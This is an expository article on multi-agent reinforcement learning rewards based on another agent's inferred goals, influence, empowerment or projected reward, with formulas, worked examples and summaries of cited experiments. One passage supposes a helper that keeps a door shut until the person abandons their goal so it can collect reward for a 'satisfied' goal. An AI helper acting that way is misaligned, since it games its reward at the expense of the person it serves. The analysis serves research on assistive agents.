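# Rewards defined over other agents' inferred goals, influence or empowerment

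## What it means to reward an agent for another agent's goals, behaviour or options

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It takes actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. The reward usually measures what the agent achieves for itself, such as points in a game. In one line of research, the reward depends instead on a second agent, human or artificial. It rises when the second agent seems to be achieving its goals, when it changes its behaviour in response to the first, or when it becomes able to do more. The first agent is called the *rewarded agent*, or the *helper* where its designers want it to assist someone. The second is called the *modelled agent*, because the rewarded agent needs some model of it to work out the reward.

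Suppose a person and a helper are in a small room divided into cells. The person has a chair to their left and a door to their right, and there is an apple beyond the door. Only the helper can open the door, and nobody has told the helper whether the person wants the apple or the chair. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, built a similar layout for two programs. The first could reach its apple only if the second stood on a switch to keep the door open.

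An *inferred-utility reward* includes the helper's estimate of the person's reward. When the person takes two steps towards the door, the helper infers that the apple is the more likely goal. It opens the door because it earns reward if the person gets the apple. An *influence reward* depends on how much the helper's action changes the probabilities of the person's next action. Opening the door earns this reward because a person who would have stayed put now walks through. An *empowerment reward* grows with how much the person's actions can affect what happens later. Opening the door increases it because the person can now reach more places.

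All three helpers open the door, but their rewards for doing so differ if the person wants the chair instead. The first helper gets no reward for opening it if it has guessed the person's goal correctly. The second is rewarded only if seeing the open door changes what the person does. The third gets the same reward as before, because the open door gives the person more options whether or not they want apples.

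### The formal pieces

Researchers describe such scenes as a *Markov game*, which consists of states, actions for each agent, a rule for how states change, and a reward for each agent:

$$s_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t^1, \dots, a_t^N), \qquad r_t^i = r^i(s_t, a_t^1, \dots, a_t^N)$$

The next state and each agent's reward depend on the current state and everyone's actions. In the room, the state records where the two stand and whether the door is open. Each learning agent looks for a *policy*, a probability for every action in every state, that maximizes the sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t^i$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less. In several of the experiments, a program with a fixed policy replaces the person.

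An *intrinsic reward* is one that the agent computes for itself. Designers add it to the reward that the task supplies, or put it in that reward's place:

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{task}} + \beta\, r_{\text{intrinsic}}$$

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) uses this sum with influence as the second term. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) adds an estimate of the human's empowerment to general requirements such as avoiding collisions.

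*Theory of mind* is psychology's term for the ability to infer another agent's goals, beliefs or intentions from its behaviour. As a computation it takes in behaviour and gives out predictions:

$$(\text{behaviour so far},\ s) \mapsto \hat{P}(a \mid s)$$

The hat marks an estimate: these are the probabilities that the observer assigns to the other agent's next action. One way to get there is *inverse planning*, which Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, proposed as an account of how people read each other's goals. The observer starts with a model of how goals produce plans and runs it backwards with Bayes' rule:

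$$P(g \mid s, a) \propto P(a \mid s, g)\, P(g)$$

A goal $g$ becomes more probable if the observed action would be sensible for an agent with that goal. In *Help or Hinder*, Ullman, Baker and colleagues extended this idea to social goals, so that an observer could infer that one agent was helping or hindering another.

The term $P(a \mid s, g)$ needs filling in, and the usual choice is to treat the other agent as *Boltzmann-rational*:

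$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_g(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q_g(s,a)$ is how good action $a$ is for someone with goal $g$. The probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, but mistakes remain possible. The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliable the agent is, from random at zero to nearly flawless at high values. Suppose a step towards the goal is worth one unit more than a step away, $\beta$ is 2, and the apple and chair start out equally likely. One step towards the door raises the probability of the apple to 88 per cent, and a second raises it to 98. The helper becomes very confident after two steps, and all of that confidence comes from the assumed formula.

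Influence and empowerment need two measures from information theory. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* gives the distance between two sets of probabilities:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

It is zero when $P$ and $Q$ agree and grows as they separate. *Mutual information* is the average of such divergences, and it gives the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you about another:

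$$I(X;Y) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}(P(Y \mid x) \,\|\, P(Y))\big]$$

Suppose the helper opens the door half the time, and a person nearby goes right with probability 0.9 if the door is open and 0.1 if it is shut, and otherwise goes left. Averaged over the helper's two actions, the person goes right half the time. Opening the door moves the probabilities from 50–50 to 90–10, which gives an influence reward equal to the divergence, 0.53 bits. Leaving the door shut gives the same reward, because the divergence measures the size of the change regardless of its direction.

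For *empowerment* the two variables are the modelled agent's actions and the states that follow:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

Empowerment is the most information an agent could send into the future through its actions, whatever it actually does. The person by the door can move left, move right or stay. With the door shut, moving right and staying leave the person in the same cell, so there are two distinguishable results, or 1 bit. With the door open there are three, or about 1.58 bits. Only distinct outcomes count. In an illustration by Du and colleagues, a robot gains nothing by opening a door that leads to the same place as another door, or one that is too small for the person to pass through.

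*Effective empowerment* is the same mutual information computed under the agent's actual behaviour, without the maximisation. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses it partly because its training data come only from current behaviour. With the door open, a person who goes right nine times in ten and left the tenth time has an effective empowerment of 0.47 bits. The two quantities are easy to confuse. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) illustrate effective empowerment with two agents locked in separate rooms, one of whom has a key and scores higher even without choosing to leave. This example fits the maximised quantity better, because an action that the agent never takes adds nothing to effective empowerment. Franzmeyer and colleagues use a simpler substitute, *choice*, which is the number or variety of states that the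 modelled agent can reach.

### Observation, model and payout

Every reward of this type has three parts: the rewarded agent's observations, the model it fits to them, and the function of that model used as the reward. The reward in the last row of the table lacks the model.

| Reward | Observation | Model | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred utility | the other agent's actions and the state | probabilities for its goals, with a rule for how goals produce actions | its estimated reward |
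| Influence | both agents' actions | its next action, given the rewarded agent's action | KL divergence from its average behaviour |
| Empowerment | the state and the results of actions | how its actions lead to later states | mutual information between the two |
| Choice | the states it passes through | the spread of its later states | their number or entropy |
| Shared reward | its actual rewards | none | a weighted sum, or a penalty for inequality |

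The formula that turns a model of another agent into a reward can be simple. In the Social MDP framework of *Incorporating Rich Social Interactions Into MDPs* (Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues, 2021), a cooperating agent adds the other's estimated reward to its own. Most of the assumptions are in the model, which experimenters sometimes supply ready-made. Jaques and colleagues first computed influence from the other agents' real policies, and fitted a model only in their third experiment. Franzmeyer and colleagues read the modelled agent's policy directly in two of their three environments. Such results are evidence about the formula, but provide little evidence about how the reward performs when a helper has to estimate everything for itself.

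Game theorists have modelled opponents since the 1950s, but for a long time people wrote most of the models by hand, usually assuming that agents were noisily rational. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) laid the groundwork for learned models. It presented ToMnet, a network that predicted what agents in small grids would do next from observations of their behaviour. One part of the network condensed an agent's past episodes into a few numbers describing its character, a second did the same for the current episode to describe its present state of mind, and a third used both to make predictions. ToMnet received the full grid and every action as input, but not the agents' rewards or policies.

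In one experiment, agents could take one of four objects, and a fifth of the agents were penalised heavily for moving. After a single episode in which an agent went out of its way for a distant object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would seek that object from any starting point. If the agent had taken the nearest object instead, ToMnet predicted that it would generally take whatever was close. Rabinowitz and colleagues then trained 120 neural-network agents of three kinds (blind, sighted without memory, sighted with memory) and tested ToMnet on 120 new ones. ToMnet separated the sighted agents without memory into left-hand and right-hand wall-followers, a division the researchers had not known about. It also passed a grid version of the Sally-Anne test, in which the observer has to predict that someone will look for an object where they last saw it.

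These are strong prediction results, but they come from very small worlds, and ToMnet predicted best for the type of agent it had trained on. ToMnet also only observed other agents, and no reward depended on its predictions. Jaques and colleagues, who describe their own model of other agents as related to this work, put a learned predictor inside the acting agent and rewarded that agent according to the predictor's output.

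### Rewards that read other agents' true rewards

Some designers skip the model and let an agent see what others actually receive. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, define a prosocial agent by

$$U_i = (1-\alpha) R_i + \alpha R_j$$

where $R_j$ is the partner's true reward and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (selfish) through 0.5 (equal weight) to 1 (selfless). In a Stag Hunt, two players each choose between hunting, which pays well only if both hunt, and foraging, which is safe. In their experiments joint hunting paid 2 and foraging paid 1. If hunting alone costs 2, a selfish player should hunt only when at least 75 per cent sure of the partner; at $\alpha = 0.5$ the same calculation gives 37.5 per cent. That is why making even one agent prosocial can tip a pair towards hunting.

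Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, subtract a penalty from an agent's reward when it earns more or less than the others. They tested groups of five agents in two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples never grow back in a patch that the agents have stripped bare. The penalty requires every agent to observe a smoothed record of every player's reward, so no agent can misjudge what another wants. In the earlier room example, a helper with this access would be rewarded when the person got what they wanted, without having to guess what that was.

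*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) starts from a similar mixture of own and others' outcomes and treats it as unknown. An outside observer receives recordings of a group and has to work out each agent's own preferences, together with how much weight, from −1 to 1, the agent puts on everyone else's welfare. (The paper calls the preferences "intrinsic rewards", a different use of the term.)

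### Why designers want a model at all

Reading another agent's true reward avoids guesswork, so the main reason to use a model instead is that the true reward may be unavailable. A programmer who wrote every agent in a simulation can give each one access to the others' rewards. People have no reward signal that an agent can read, and *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* notes that they may act against their stated goals, not know their goals, or change their minds. Franzmeyer and colleagues add that human preferences can be ambiguous or contradictory. Jaques and colleagues cite both Peysakhovich and Lerer and Hughes and colleagues when they call the assumption of visible rewards possibly unrealistic. This objection matters a great deal for a robot that works among strangers, but little for a fleet of robots with one owner.

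A second justification is that agents who pursue only their own task rewards often fail to cooperate. Hughes and colleagues found that ordinary learners failed to find a socially beneficial outcome in either game. Giving every agent the group's total reward doesn't reliably fix this, because one agent may do the work while another, who receives the same reward, never learns to contribute. They call this the lazy agent problem. Peysakhovich and Lerer found that selfish learners tend to settle on foraging when the penalty for hunting alone is large enough, since a little doubt about whether the partner will hunt makes foraging attractive as the safe choice, and each choice to forage adds to the doubt.

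This second argument supports social rewards in general, whether modelled or shared. Using other agents' true rewards doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Peysakhovich and Lerer made every agent prosocial in a five-player game where the group's success depended on whoever made the least effort, and the agents still coordinated poorly. So the main reason to build rewards on a model is that an agent may not have access to the others' true rewards.

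A helper whose reward comes from a model of a person, instead of the person's true reward, can go wrong when the model is wrong. The person may be mistaken about where the door is, in which case the Boltzmann formula misinterprets every step, or may want something missing from the helper's list of goals. A helper rewarded only for the person's options needs no such list, but it still relies on a model of what the person can do and what those actions lead to.

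The other question arises because the helper and the person share the room, so the helper's actions affect the behaviour that the model learns from. Suppose the helper leaves the door shut until the person gives up on the apple and sits down. The person's latest steps now fit the chair, so the estimated goal changes from the apple to the chair, and the helper can receive a reward for a satisfied goal even though the door never opened. Whether training pushes a helper towards this conduct is a separate question from whether the model is accurate, because the model's estimate of what the person wants may be correct by the time they sit down.

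## Rewards that include an estimate of what another agent wants

An inferred-utility reward adds what the rewarded agent earns from its own task to a weighted estimate of what the modelled agent earns:

$$R_i = r_i + w\,\hat{r}_j, \qquad \hat{r}_j = \sum_g P(g \mid \text{behaviour so far})\; r_g$$

Agent $i$ doesn't know which goal $g$ agent $j$ has, so it averages the reward $j$ would get under each candidate goal, giving more weight to more probable goals. This average, multiplied by $w$, is part of $i$'s own reward. Agent $i$ helps $j$ when $w$ is positive, because $i$ gains when $j$ gains, hinders $j$ when $w$ is negative, and is an ordinary selfish learner when $w = 0$.

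David Levine's 1998 economic model of altruism and spite already combined a player's own payoff with a weighted version of the other player's. Tejwani and colleagues describe it as mathematically equivalent to the simplest social version of their own framework. Players in an economic experiment usually know the payoffs from the rules, but in other settings an agent has to infer them, for instance with the inverse planning used in *Help or Hinder* (2009).

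Take the room with the door again, and suppose the helper starts out thinking that the apple (goal A) and the chair (goal B) are equally likely. The person takes one step. Someone who wanted the apple would take that step with probability 0.8, and someone who wanted the chair would take it with probability 0.3:

$$P(A \mid \text{step}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.40}{0.55} = 0.727$$

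Suppose an open door is worth 1 to a person who wants the apple and 0 to a person who wants the chair, $w$ is 0.5, and opening the door carries a penalty of 0.4 for the helper. Opening it is worth 0.25 to the helper before the step and 0.36 after it, both less than the penalty. A second step of the same kind raises the probability that the person wants the apple to 0.877 and the value of opening the door to 0.44, so the helper opens it.

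An agent with $w = -0.5$ that watches the same two steps also arrives at an estimate of 0.877, but it would give up as much as 0.44 of its own reward to keep the door shut. The inference is the same in both cases, so a better model of what someone wants makes an agent better at obstructing them as well as at helping them.

### Five social interactions as reward functions

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the single-agent version of a Markov game. In the Social MDPs of Tejwani and colleagues, each agent has a physical goal, such as pushing a log to a construction site, and a social goal towards another agent. Its reward is

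$$R_i^l = r(g_i) + \xi_{ij}^l - c(a_i)$$

where $r(g_i)$ is the reward for the physical goal, $\xi_{ij}^l$ is the social part and $c(a_i)$ is the cost of the action. An earlier version of the framework had only the weight $w$ and could therefore represent only help and hindrance. The extended version has a separate rule for each of five interactions from microsociology, the study of face-to-face encounters: cooperation, conflict, competition, coercion and exchange.

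The superscript $l$ is the level of reasoning. A level-0 agent has no social goal. A level-1 agent has one, but treats everyone else as having only physical goals. A level-2 agent allows that others may have social goals too.

Agent $i$ begins with uniform beliefs about $j$'s physical and social goals. After every move it revises its belief about the social goal by asking how likely $j$'s last action was under each possibility:

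$$P(\xi_j \mid s, a) \propto P_{\text{previous}}(\xi_j) \sum_{g_j} P(a_j \mid s, \xi_j, g_j)\; T(s' \mid s, a)$$

The agent updates its belief about the physical goal according to how well each possible goal explains all the states so far, averaged over the possible social goals. Each update has to average over the other goal, which is also unknown, because the same action can have two explanations. A robot pushing an axe towards a tree may want the axe there, or it may be bringing the axe to a partner who wants it there.

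Agent $i$ then predicts $j$'s next move by solving $j$'s decision problem at one level lower, using the Boltzmann rule to allow for mistakes. If $i$ is at level 2, it must solve $j$'s problem at level 1, which requires solving $i$'s problem at level 0, an ordinary MDP. Finally, $i$ puts its estimates into its own reward and chooses the action with the highest expected long-run value.

For each social goal, the table gives the term that $i$ adds to its reward. $\hat{R}_j$ is $i$'s estimate of $j$'s total reward, including the social part, and $\hat{g}_j$ is $i$'s estimate of $j$'s physical goal.

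| Social goal of $i$ | Added at level 1 | Added above level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | $r(\hat{g}_j)$ | $\hat{R}_j$ |
| Conflict | $-r(\hat{g}_j)$ | $-\hat{R}_j$ |
| Competition | $-r(\hat{g}_j)$ | $\hat{R}_j$ if $j$ seems to want cooperation or exchange; $-\hat{R}_j$ if conflict or competition; if coercion, plus when the two physical goals match and minus when they differ |
| Coercion | $r(g_i)$ | $r(g_i) + \hat{R}_j$ if $j$ seems to want cooperation or exchange; $r(g_i) - \hat{R}_j$ if conflict or coercion |
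| Exchange | not possible | $n\,r(\hat{g}_j) + \hat{R}_j$ with a small positive $n$, if $j$ also wants to exchange |

In the coercion row, agent $i$ counts its own goal twice, because that goal is already in its reward. At level 1 this makes it selfish. Above level 1, facing a cooperative partner, its reward is $2r(g_i) + \hat{R}_j$, whereas a cooperating agent has $r(g_i) + \hat{R}_j$. The two rewards differ only in the weight on the agent's own goal, and neither has a term for threats or for what the partner would agree to. Because both use the same estimate of the partner, whatever an agent has learned about a partner in order to cooperate is also enough to coerce it.

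### Whether people recognise the interactions

Tejwani and colleagues tested the framework in a 10-by-10 grid with two landmarks and two robots, one yellow and one red, which could push an axe, a log and a water bucket. The robots had either the same physical goal or different ones, and each robot had one of the five social goals or none, which makes 72 scenarios. A level-2 Social MDP controlled the yellow robot. Twelve people recruited on Mechanical Turk watched videos of all 72 scenarios and rated after every move how confident they were that each interaction was taking place.

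By the end of a video, people's most confident answer matched the intended interaction 82 per cent of the time. Three models then classified the interactions in the same videos. One was the inverse-planning model from *Help or Hinder*, and another used cues in the robots' movements.

| | Cooperation | Conflict | Competition | Coercion | Exchange | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.4 | 95.2 | 62.3 | 72.4 | 87.6 | 82.3 |
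| Social MDP | 84.5 | 85.1 | 47.1 | 65.1 | 81.4 | 72.6 |
| Inverse planning | 76.3 | 78.4 | 26.1 | 28.3 | 19.7 | 45.7 |
| Cue-based | 46.1 | 43.4 | 12.7 | 15.6 | 8.3 | 25.2 |

For cooperation and conflict, the Social MDP beat inverse planning by only seven or eight points. Most of its lead comes from competition, coercion and exchange. It also had an advantage over the two other methods because it recognised the interactions with the same formulas that had produced the videos. Better evidence is that its confidence correlated with people's at 0.78 overall, ranging from 0.86 for cooperation to 0.64 for competition and coercion.

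People and the Social MDP both did worst on competition, perhaps partly because of the definitions. A competitor that faces a cooperative partner has the same reward as a cooperator, so an observer may be unable to tell the two apart by their movements. In one scenario, people saw no social interaction, while the model assigned a probability of about 60 per cent to the robots competing.

The study is modest, with twelve raters and one small grid, but carefully enumerated. It supports the claim that the formulas produce behaviour that people would call helping or hindering. The accuracy figures don't measure how much better off a helped robot ended up.

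### When both agents care about each other

A level-1 helper values what the other agent gets from its physical goal. If the other agent cares about the helper too, part of what it wants is the helper's success, which includes its own success, and so on. Suppose two agents each value the other's *total* utility with weight $w$:

$$U_1 = r_1 + w U_2, \qquad U_2 = r_2 + w U_1$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

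$$U_1 = \frac{r_1 + w r_2}{1 - w^2}$$

With $w = 0.5$, $r_1 = 1$ and $r_2 = 2$, agent 1's utility is 2.67. At level 1 it would be $1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$. Level 2 gives 2.25, level 3 gives 2.5, and higher levels approach 2.67. The total rises steeply as $w$ approaches 1. It is 14.7 at $w = 0.9$ and about 150 at $w = 0.99$, and it has no finite value at $w = 1$. Cooperation in a Social MDP has a weight of exactly 1. If two agents with these rewards cooperated, agent 1's total would be 3 at level 1, 4 at level 2 and 6 at level 3, and it would keep growing with every level. The total stays finite only because a Social MDP has a fixed highest level.

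The formula is the level-1 reward, $r_1 + w r_2$, multiplied by a constant, so a larger total doesn't by itself change what the agent prefers. The size matters when the constant doesn't multiply everything the agent weighs, such as a penalty for moving. If earning these rewards required a move with a penalty of 2.5, a level-1 agent with $w = 0.5$ would stay put and a fully recursive one would move.

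Stopping the recursion partway can also change the relative weight of the two rewards. A level-2 agent with $w = 0.5$ maximises $1.25 r_1 + 0.5 r_2$, because it counts its own reward directly and again through the other agent, which also values that reward. Relative to its own reward, the weight on the other agent's reward drops from 0.5 to 0.4.

The levels make more difference to how an agent interprets behaviour. A level-1 observer assumes that everyone else is selfish, so when it sees one robot carry an axe to another, it must conclude that the first robot wants the axe there. Tejwani and colleagues point out that a level-1 player can help another player, but not one whose aim is to help a third.

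Nested reasoning can carry expectations as well as weights. Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, penalise an agent for giving its partner less than it believes the partner expects:

$$r_i^{\text{guilt}} = -\theta \max(0,\; \phi_j - r_j)$$

Agent $i$ estimates the payoff its partner expects, $\phi_j$, from its beliefs about whether the partner will cooperate and whether the partner thinks $i$ will. The guilt sensitivity $\theta$ scales the penalty for leaving the partner with less than that. In one of the paper's Stag Hunts, joint hunting pays each player 40, trapping hares pays 30 if the partner hunts and 20 if the partner also traps, and hunting alone pays nothing. Suppose $i$ believes that its partner expects 28, and the partner traps. If $i$ also traps, the partner gets 20, which is 8 less than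 expected, and $i$ receives $20 - 8\theta$. If $i$ hunts, it gets nothing, but the partner gets 30 and $i$ has no guilt penalty. When $\theta$ is above 2.5, $i$ therefore does better by hunting, even though the partner traps.

If the partner expects 20 or less, no amount of guilt sensitivity has this effect, so a guilt-averse agent can gain from partners with low expectations. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, agents that tracked their partner's expectations learned to hunt together more often than guilt-averse agents that didn't, and the difference was clearest when both started out unlikely to cooperate.

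### Estimating the reward from behaviour

Social MDPs estimate the other agent's goal by choosing from a short list that the designer supplies. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead fits a reward function to the other agent's behavior. *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues, 2022) uses this method to build an agent that has its own task and shares its environment with another agent with a fixed policy.

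Their method first trains a network to predict the other agent's actions, and treats the network's outputs as estimates $\hat{Q}$ of how good each action is for that agent. The value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so subtracting the second part recovers the first:

$$\hat{r}_j = \hat{Q}(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a')$$

The learning agent then mixes this estimate with its own reward:

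$$R_i = \beta\, r_i + (1-\beta)\, L\, \hat{r}_j$$

The factor $L$ rescales the estimate so that the two agents' reward functions have the same overall size. Some such step is unavoidable, because behaviour shows which outcomes an agent prefers but reveals little about how strongly it prefers them. For example, a starving person and a slightly hungry one can take the same path to an apple. Setting the sizes equal assumes that both agents have as much at stake, and nothing the helper observes confirms this.

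The selfishness $\beta$ changes with the situation. The agent compares how good the next state is for the other agent with how good it is for itself, scales the difference to lie between −1 and 1, multiplies it by a constant and passes it through a curve that runs from 0 to 1. With a constant of 4, $\beta$ is 0.98 when an action is far better for the other agent than for itself, 0.5 when it is equally good for both and 0.02 when it is far worse for the other agent. Unlike a fixed weight, this lets an agent protect itself from a predator however much the predator would gain from eating it.

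Senadeera and colleagues report that their agent avoided harm in an adversarial environment and gave help in an assistive one, with no significant loss on its own task. But *EMOTE* (2023) later used the sympathy method as a baseline and found that the rewards it inferred changed from one environment to another. In one adversarial setting, it failed to infer that being harmed was bad for the other agent. In a second, it inferred a strongly negative reward for harm, and the harm rate fell, although it won less often than the paper's own method. Putting more weight on the other agent's estimated reward won't prevent harm in the first setting, because the estimate doesn't count the harm as bad.

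### Projecting one's own values onto the other agent

A helper can also skip the other agent's behaviour and ask how it would fare in the other's position. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, built this from two neural networks. One learns the ordinary value $Q$ of each action for the agent itself. The other learns an empathic value, and its training target averages the agent's own value with the value of an imagined state in which the two agents have swapped places:

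$$y^{\text{emp}} = \beta\, y + (1-\beta)\, \gamma \max_{a} Q(s^{\text{swapped}}, a)$$

Here $y$ is the usual target and $\beta$ is again the selfishness. The agent is an ordinary learner when $\beta = 1$ and maximises only its estimate of the other agent's reward when $\beta = 0$.

In the first experiment, a robot shared a grid with a cat that wandered at random. The robot earned 1 for every step it stayed operative, up to 500 steps. In a collision, the one above or to the right harmed the other. Harm to the robot ended the episode, and a harmed cat left the grid. A selfish robot did well by harming the cat, since the cat was the only danger. Less selfish robots learned more slowly and survived for less time during training, but they eventually learned to stay operative without harming the cat. The robot had learned from its own collisions that they were bad, and the swap extended this to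 the cat. Setting up the swap required knowing the cat's position even when the robot could not see it.

The method works because the robot and the cat have the same reason to avoid collisions. If the helper by the door is rewarded for reaching its charger, then when it swaps places with the person, it learns how well placed the person is to reach a charger. It would open a door with a charger behind it and leave the apple door shut, however many steps the person took towards the apple. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards are specific to an agent or a task, and suggest using projection as a starting assumption when an agent meets a new kind of agent. Senadeera and colleagues call the assumption of shared goals the method's main limitation.

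Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, carry projection over to groups in which every agent is learning. Each agent fits a model $f_i$ of its own reward and applies it to what it sees happen to the others:

$$\hat{r}_{ij} = f_i(o_j, a_j, o_j')$$

where $o_j$ and $o_j'$ are what agent $j$ observes before and after its action $a_j$. These estimates then take the place of the true rewards in existing formulas, such as the inequality penalty that Hughes and colleagues used. If everyone has the same reward function, $\hat{r}_{ij}$ approximates $j$'s reward. If not, it is the reward that $i$ would have received in $j$'s place.

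The test games were Cleanup, a version of Harvest, and Escape Room, where some agents must give up reward to pull a lever that lets others leave. In all three, the best agents with projected rewards earned more as a group than selfish learners. In Escape Room and Cleanup, they matched agents that could see everyone's true rewards. With the inequality penalty in Cleanup, they produced more than those agents, and the worst-off agent received over twice as much. In Harvest, true rewards gave the higher total, though nearly all of the extra went to a single agent.

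These results are good, but the conditions favoured projection because every agent in the main experiments earned its rewards from the same events. Even so, an agent that only ever cleans may stop seeing rewards for apples, which makes its model of its own reward less accurate at estimating what an apple is worth to another agent. Mohamed and colleagues addressed this by replaying the agent's own rewarded experiences during training. Total past reward can also be a misleading measure of how well off an agent is. An agent that has just cleaned the river looks badly off even though apples will soon grow for it, so one variant also estimates what each agent is likely to earn later.

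Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, try to remove the dependence on the helper's own task. Their agent learns the values of states under many randomly generated rewards and uses those values to judge how the other agent is doing. The setting comes from a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step, with no reward for rescuing anyone and no penalty for breaking vats. An agent that enters a vat is stuck for the rest of the episode, so it can learn from its own experience how being trapped affects its rewards. A trapped agent can collect very little under any reward, which is presumably why random rewards are enough for it to learn that being in a vat is bad.

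In a layout where rescuing the person required a detour, an agent with only the task reward never rescued them. With the empathy term added, the agent rescued them in 99.8 per cent of episodes. Bussmann and colleagues' Empathic DQN rescued people when the vat was near the shortest path to the goal but did poorly when the rescue required a detour.

A further term penalises damage to the surroundings, with more mixed results. In an empty room with a vat in the way, the penalty raised the share of vats left intact from 4 per cent to over 99 per cent. But in the hardest rescue layout, 52 per cent of the vats survived with the penalty and 56 per cent without it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the agent avoids unnecessary breakage while rescuing.

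The vat experiments show an advantage of projection over inverse reinforcement learning, which would have no behaviour to learn from because the trapped person never moves. Projection works even when the person does nothing, provided that the helper has been in a similar position and minded it.

In every method so far, the observer also knows from the start which object in the scene is the other agent. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) aims to remove that assumption by inferring what counts as an agent, and what policy it follows, from a stream of observations alone. The longer-term aim is to combine the observer's own policy with the inferred one into a joint policy.

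### Prediction without concern

An agent can predict a partner very well and give no weight to how the partner fares. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, separate the two. Active inference is a theory, originally from neuroscience, in which agents choose the actions that minimise a quantity called expected free energy. In this model the quantity comes down to expected payoff with the sign reversed, plus a bonus for learning about the partner in some versions. An agent with empathy $\lambda$ therefore maximises

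$$(1-\lambda)\, r_i + \lambda\, r_j$$

This is the formula from the start of the section with $w = \lambda/(1-\lambda)$. The game is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The agents read each other's payoffs from these rules and infer only how the partner will act and how much the partner cares.

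Pairs of agents that modelled their partners cooperated with each other in 95 per cent of rounds when both had $\lambda = 0.6$, and never when both had $\lambda = 0$. When both agents had the same $\lambda$, mutual cooperation rose from 20 per cent of rounds at 0.3 to 53 per cent at 0.4 and 83 per cent at 0.5. Learning about the partner helped a little near the threshold. Against a partner with $\lambda = 0.7$, it raised mutual cooperation from 47 to 53 per cent for an agent at 0.4, but only from 1.8 to 2.2 per cent for an agent at 0.2.

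An agent with $\lambda = 0.6$ kept cooperating with a selfish partner that defected, and ended up almost 5 points a round behind. Against a defector, cooperating is worth $5\lambda$ to the agent and defecting is worth 1, so it prefers to cooperate whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.2. Against a cooperator the threshold is 0.4, so above 0.4 the agent prefers to cooperate whatever the partner does. Better prediction couldn't change this, because the agent already knew that the partner would defect, and in its reward the partner's 5 points outweighed its own loss. An unconditional weight on another agent's reward has this effect in any game with a similar structure. Avoiding it requires a weight that depends on how the partner behaves.

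Negative weights made almost no difference in this game. Spiteful pairs defected together in every round and merely selfish pairs did so in 99.9 per cent of rounds, so an observer who saw only this game couldn't tell spiteful agents from selfish ones.

### How people infer each other's motives

People face the same difficulty of reading motives from choices, and Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, measured how they deal with it. In their experiments a chooser picks between two fixed ways of paying themselves and another person, who has no say. An observer predicts the choice. One of the utility functions they consider is

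$$U = v_{\text{self}}\, x^k + v_{\text{other}}\, y^k - a \max(y - x, 0)^k - b \max(x - y, 0)^k$$

where $x$ is the chooser's payoff and $y$ the other person's. The two $v$ weights measure self-interest and altruism, $a$ measures dislike of being behind, $b$ dislike of being ahead, and $k$ how sensitivity grows with the amounts. Their Utility Bayesian Model starts with a spread of beliefs over these numbers and reweights it with Bayes' rule after every choice.

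An observer can learn little about a chooser's goals from most choices. For example, if one option gives the chooser 4 more than the alternative and the other person 2 more, it will be taken by a chooser who wants the largest total, a selfish one, and a competitive one who wants the largest lead. If the option instead gives the chooser 2 more and the other person 4 more, only the competitive chooser will reject it. To distinguish the other two, the observer needs a choice in which the option with the larger total gives the chooser less. In simulations with random payoffs, the correlation between the model's estimate of altruism and the true value reached 0.89 after 24 choices.

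To compare the model with people, Stanley and colleagues had 83 participants predict the choices of four programmed characters: one utilitarian, one selfish, one competitive and one that preferred to lose. The participants later predicted one another's choices as well. The Utility Bayesian Model fitted their predictions better than non-Bayesian alternatives and over 15,000 models that sort others into types. People seem to place each other on a continuous scale. This is some evidence against the five separate categories of a Social MDP as a description of how people think, although a designer may still find them convenient for specifying what a robot should do.

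In the same experiments, most participants put a reliably positive weight on a stranger's payoff but weighted their own about nine times as heavily. That is a $w$ of roughly 0.11, or $\lambda = 0.1$ in the notation of Albarracin and colleagues, whose agents at that level cooperated with each other in fewer than 1 per cent of rounds. The comparison is rough because people also care about inequality and, outside the laboratory, about their reputation. It suggests that a small weight on others' payoffs can't explain human cooperation without those other motives.

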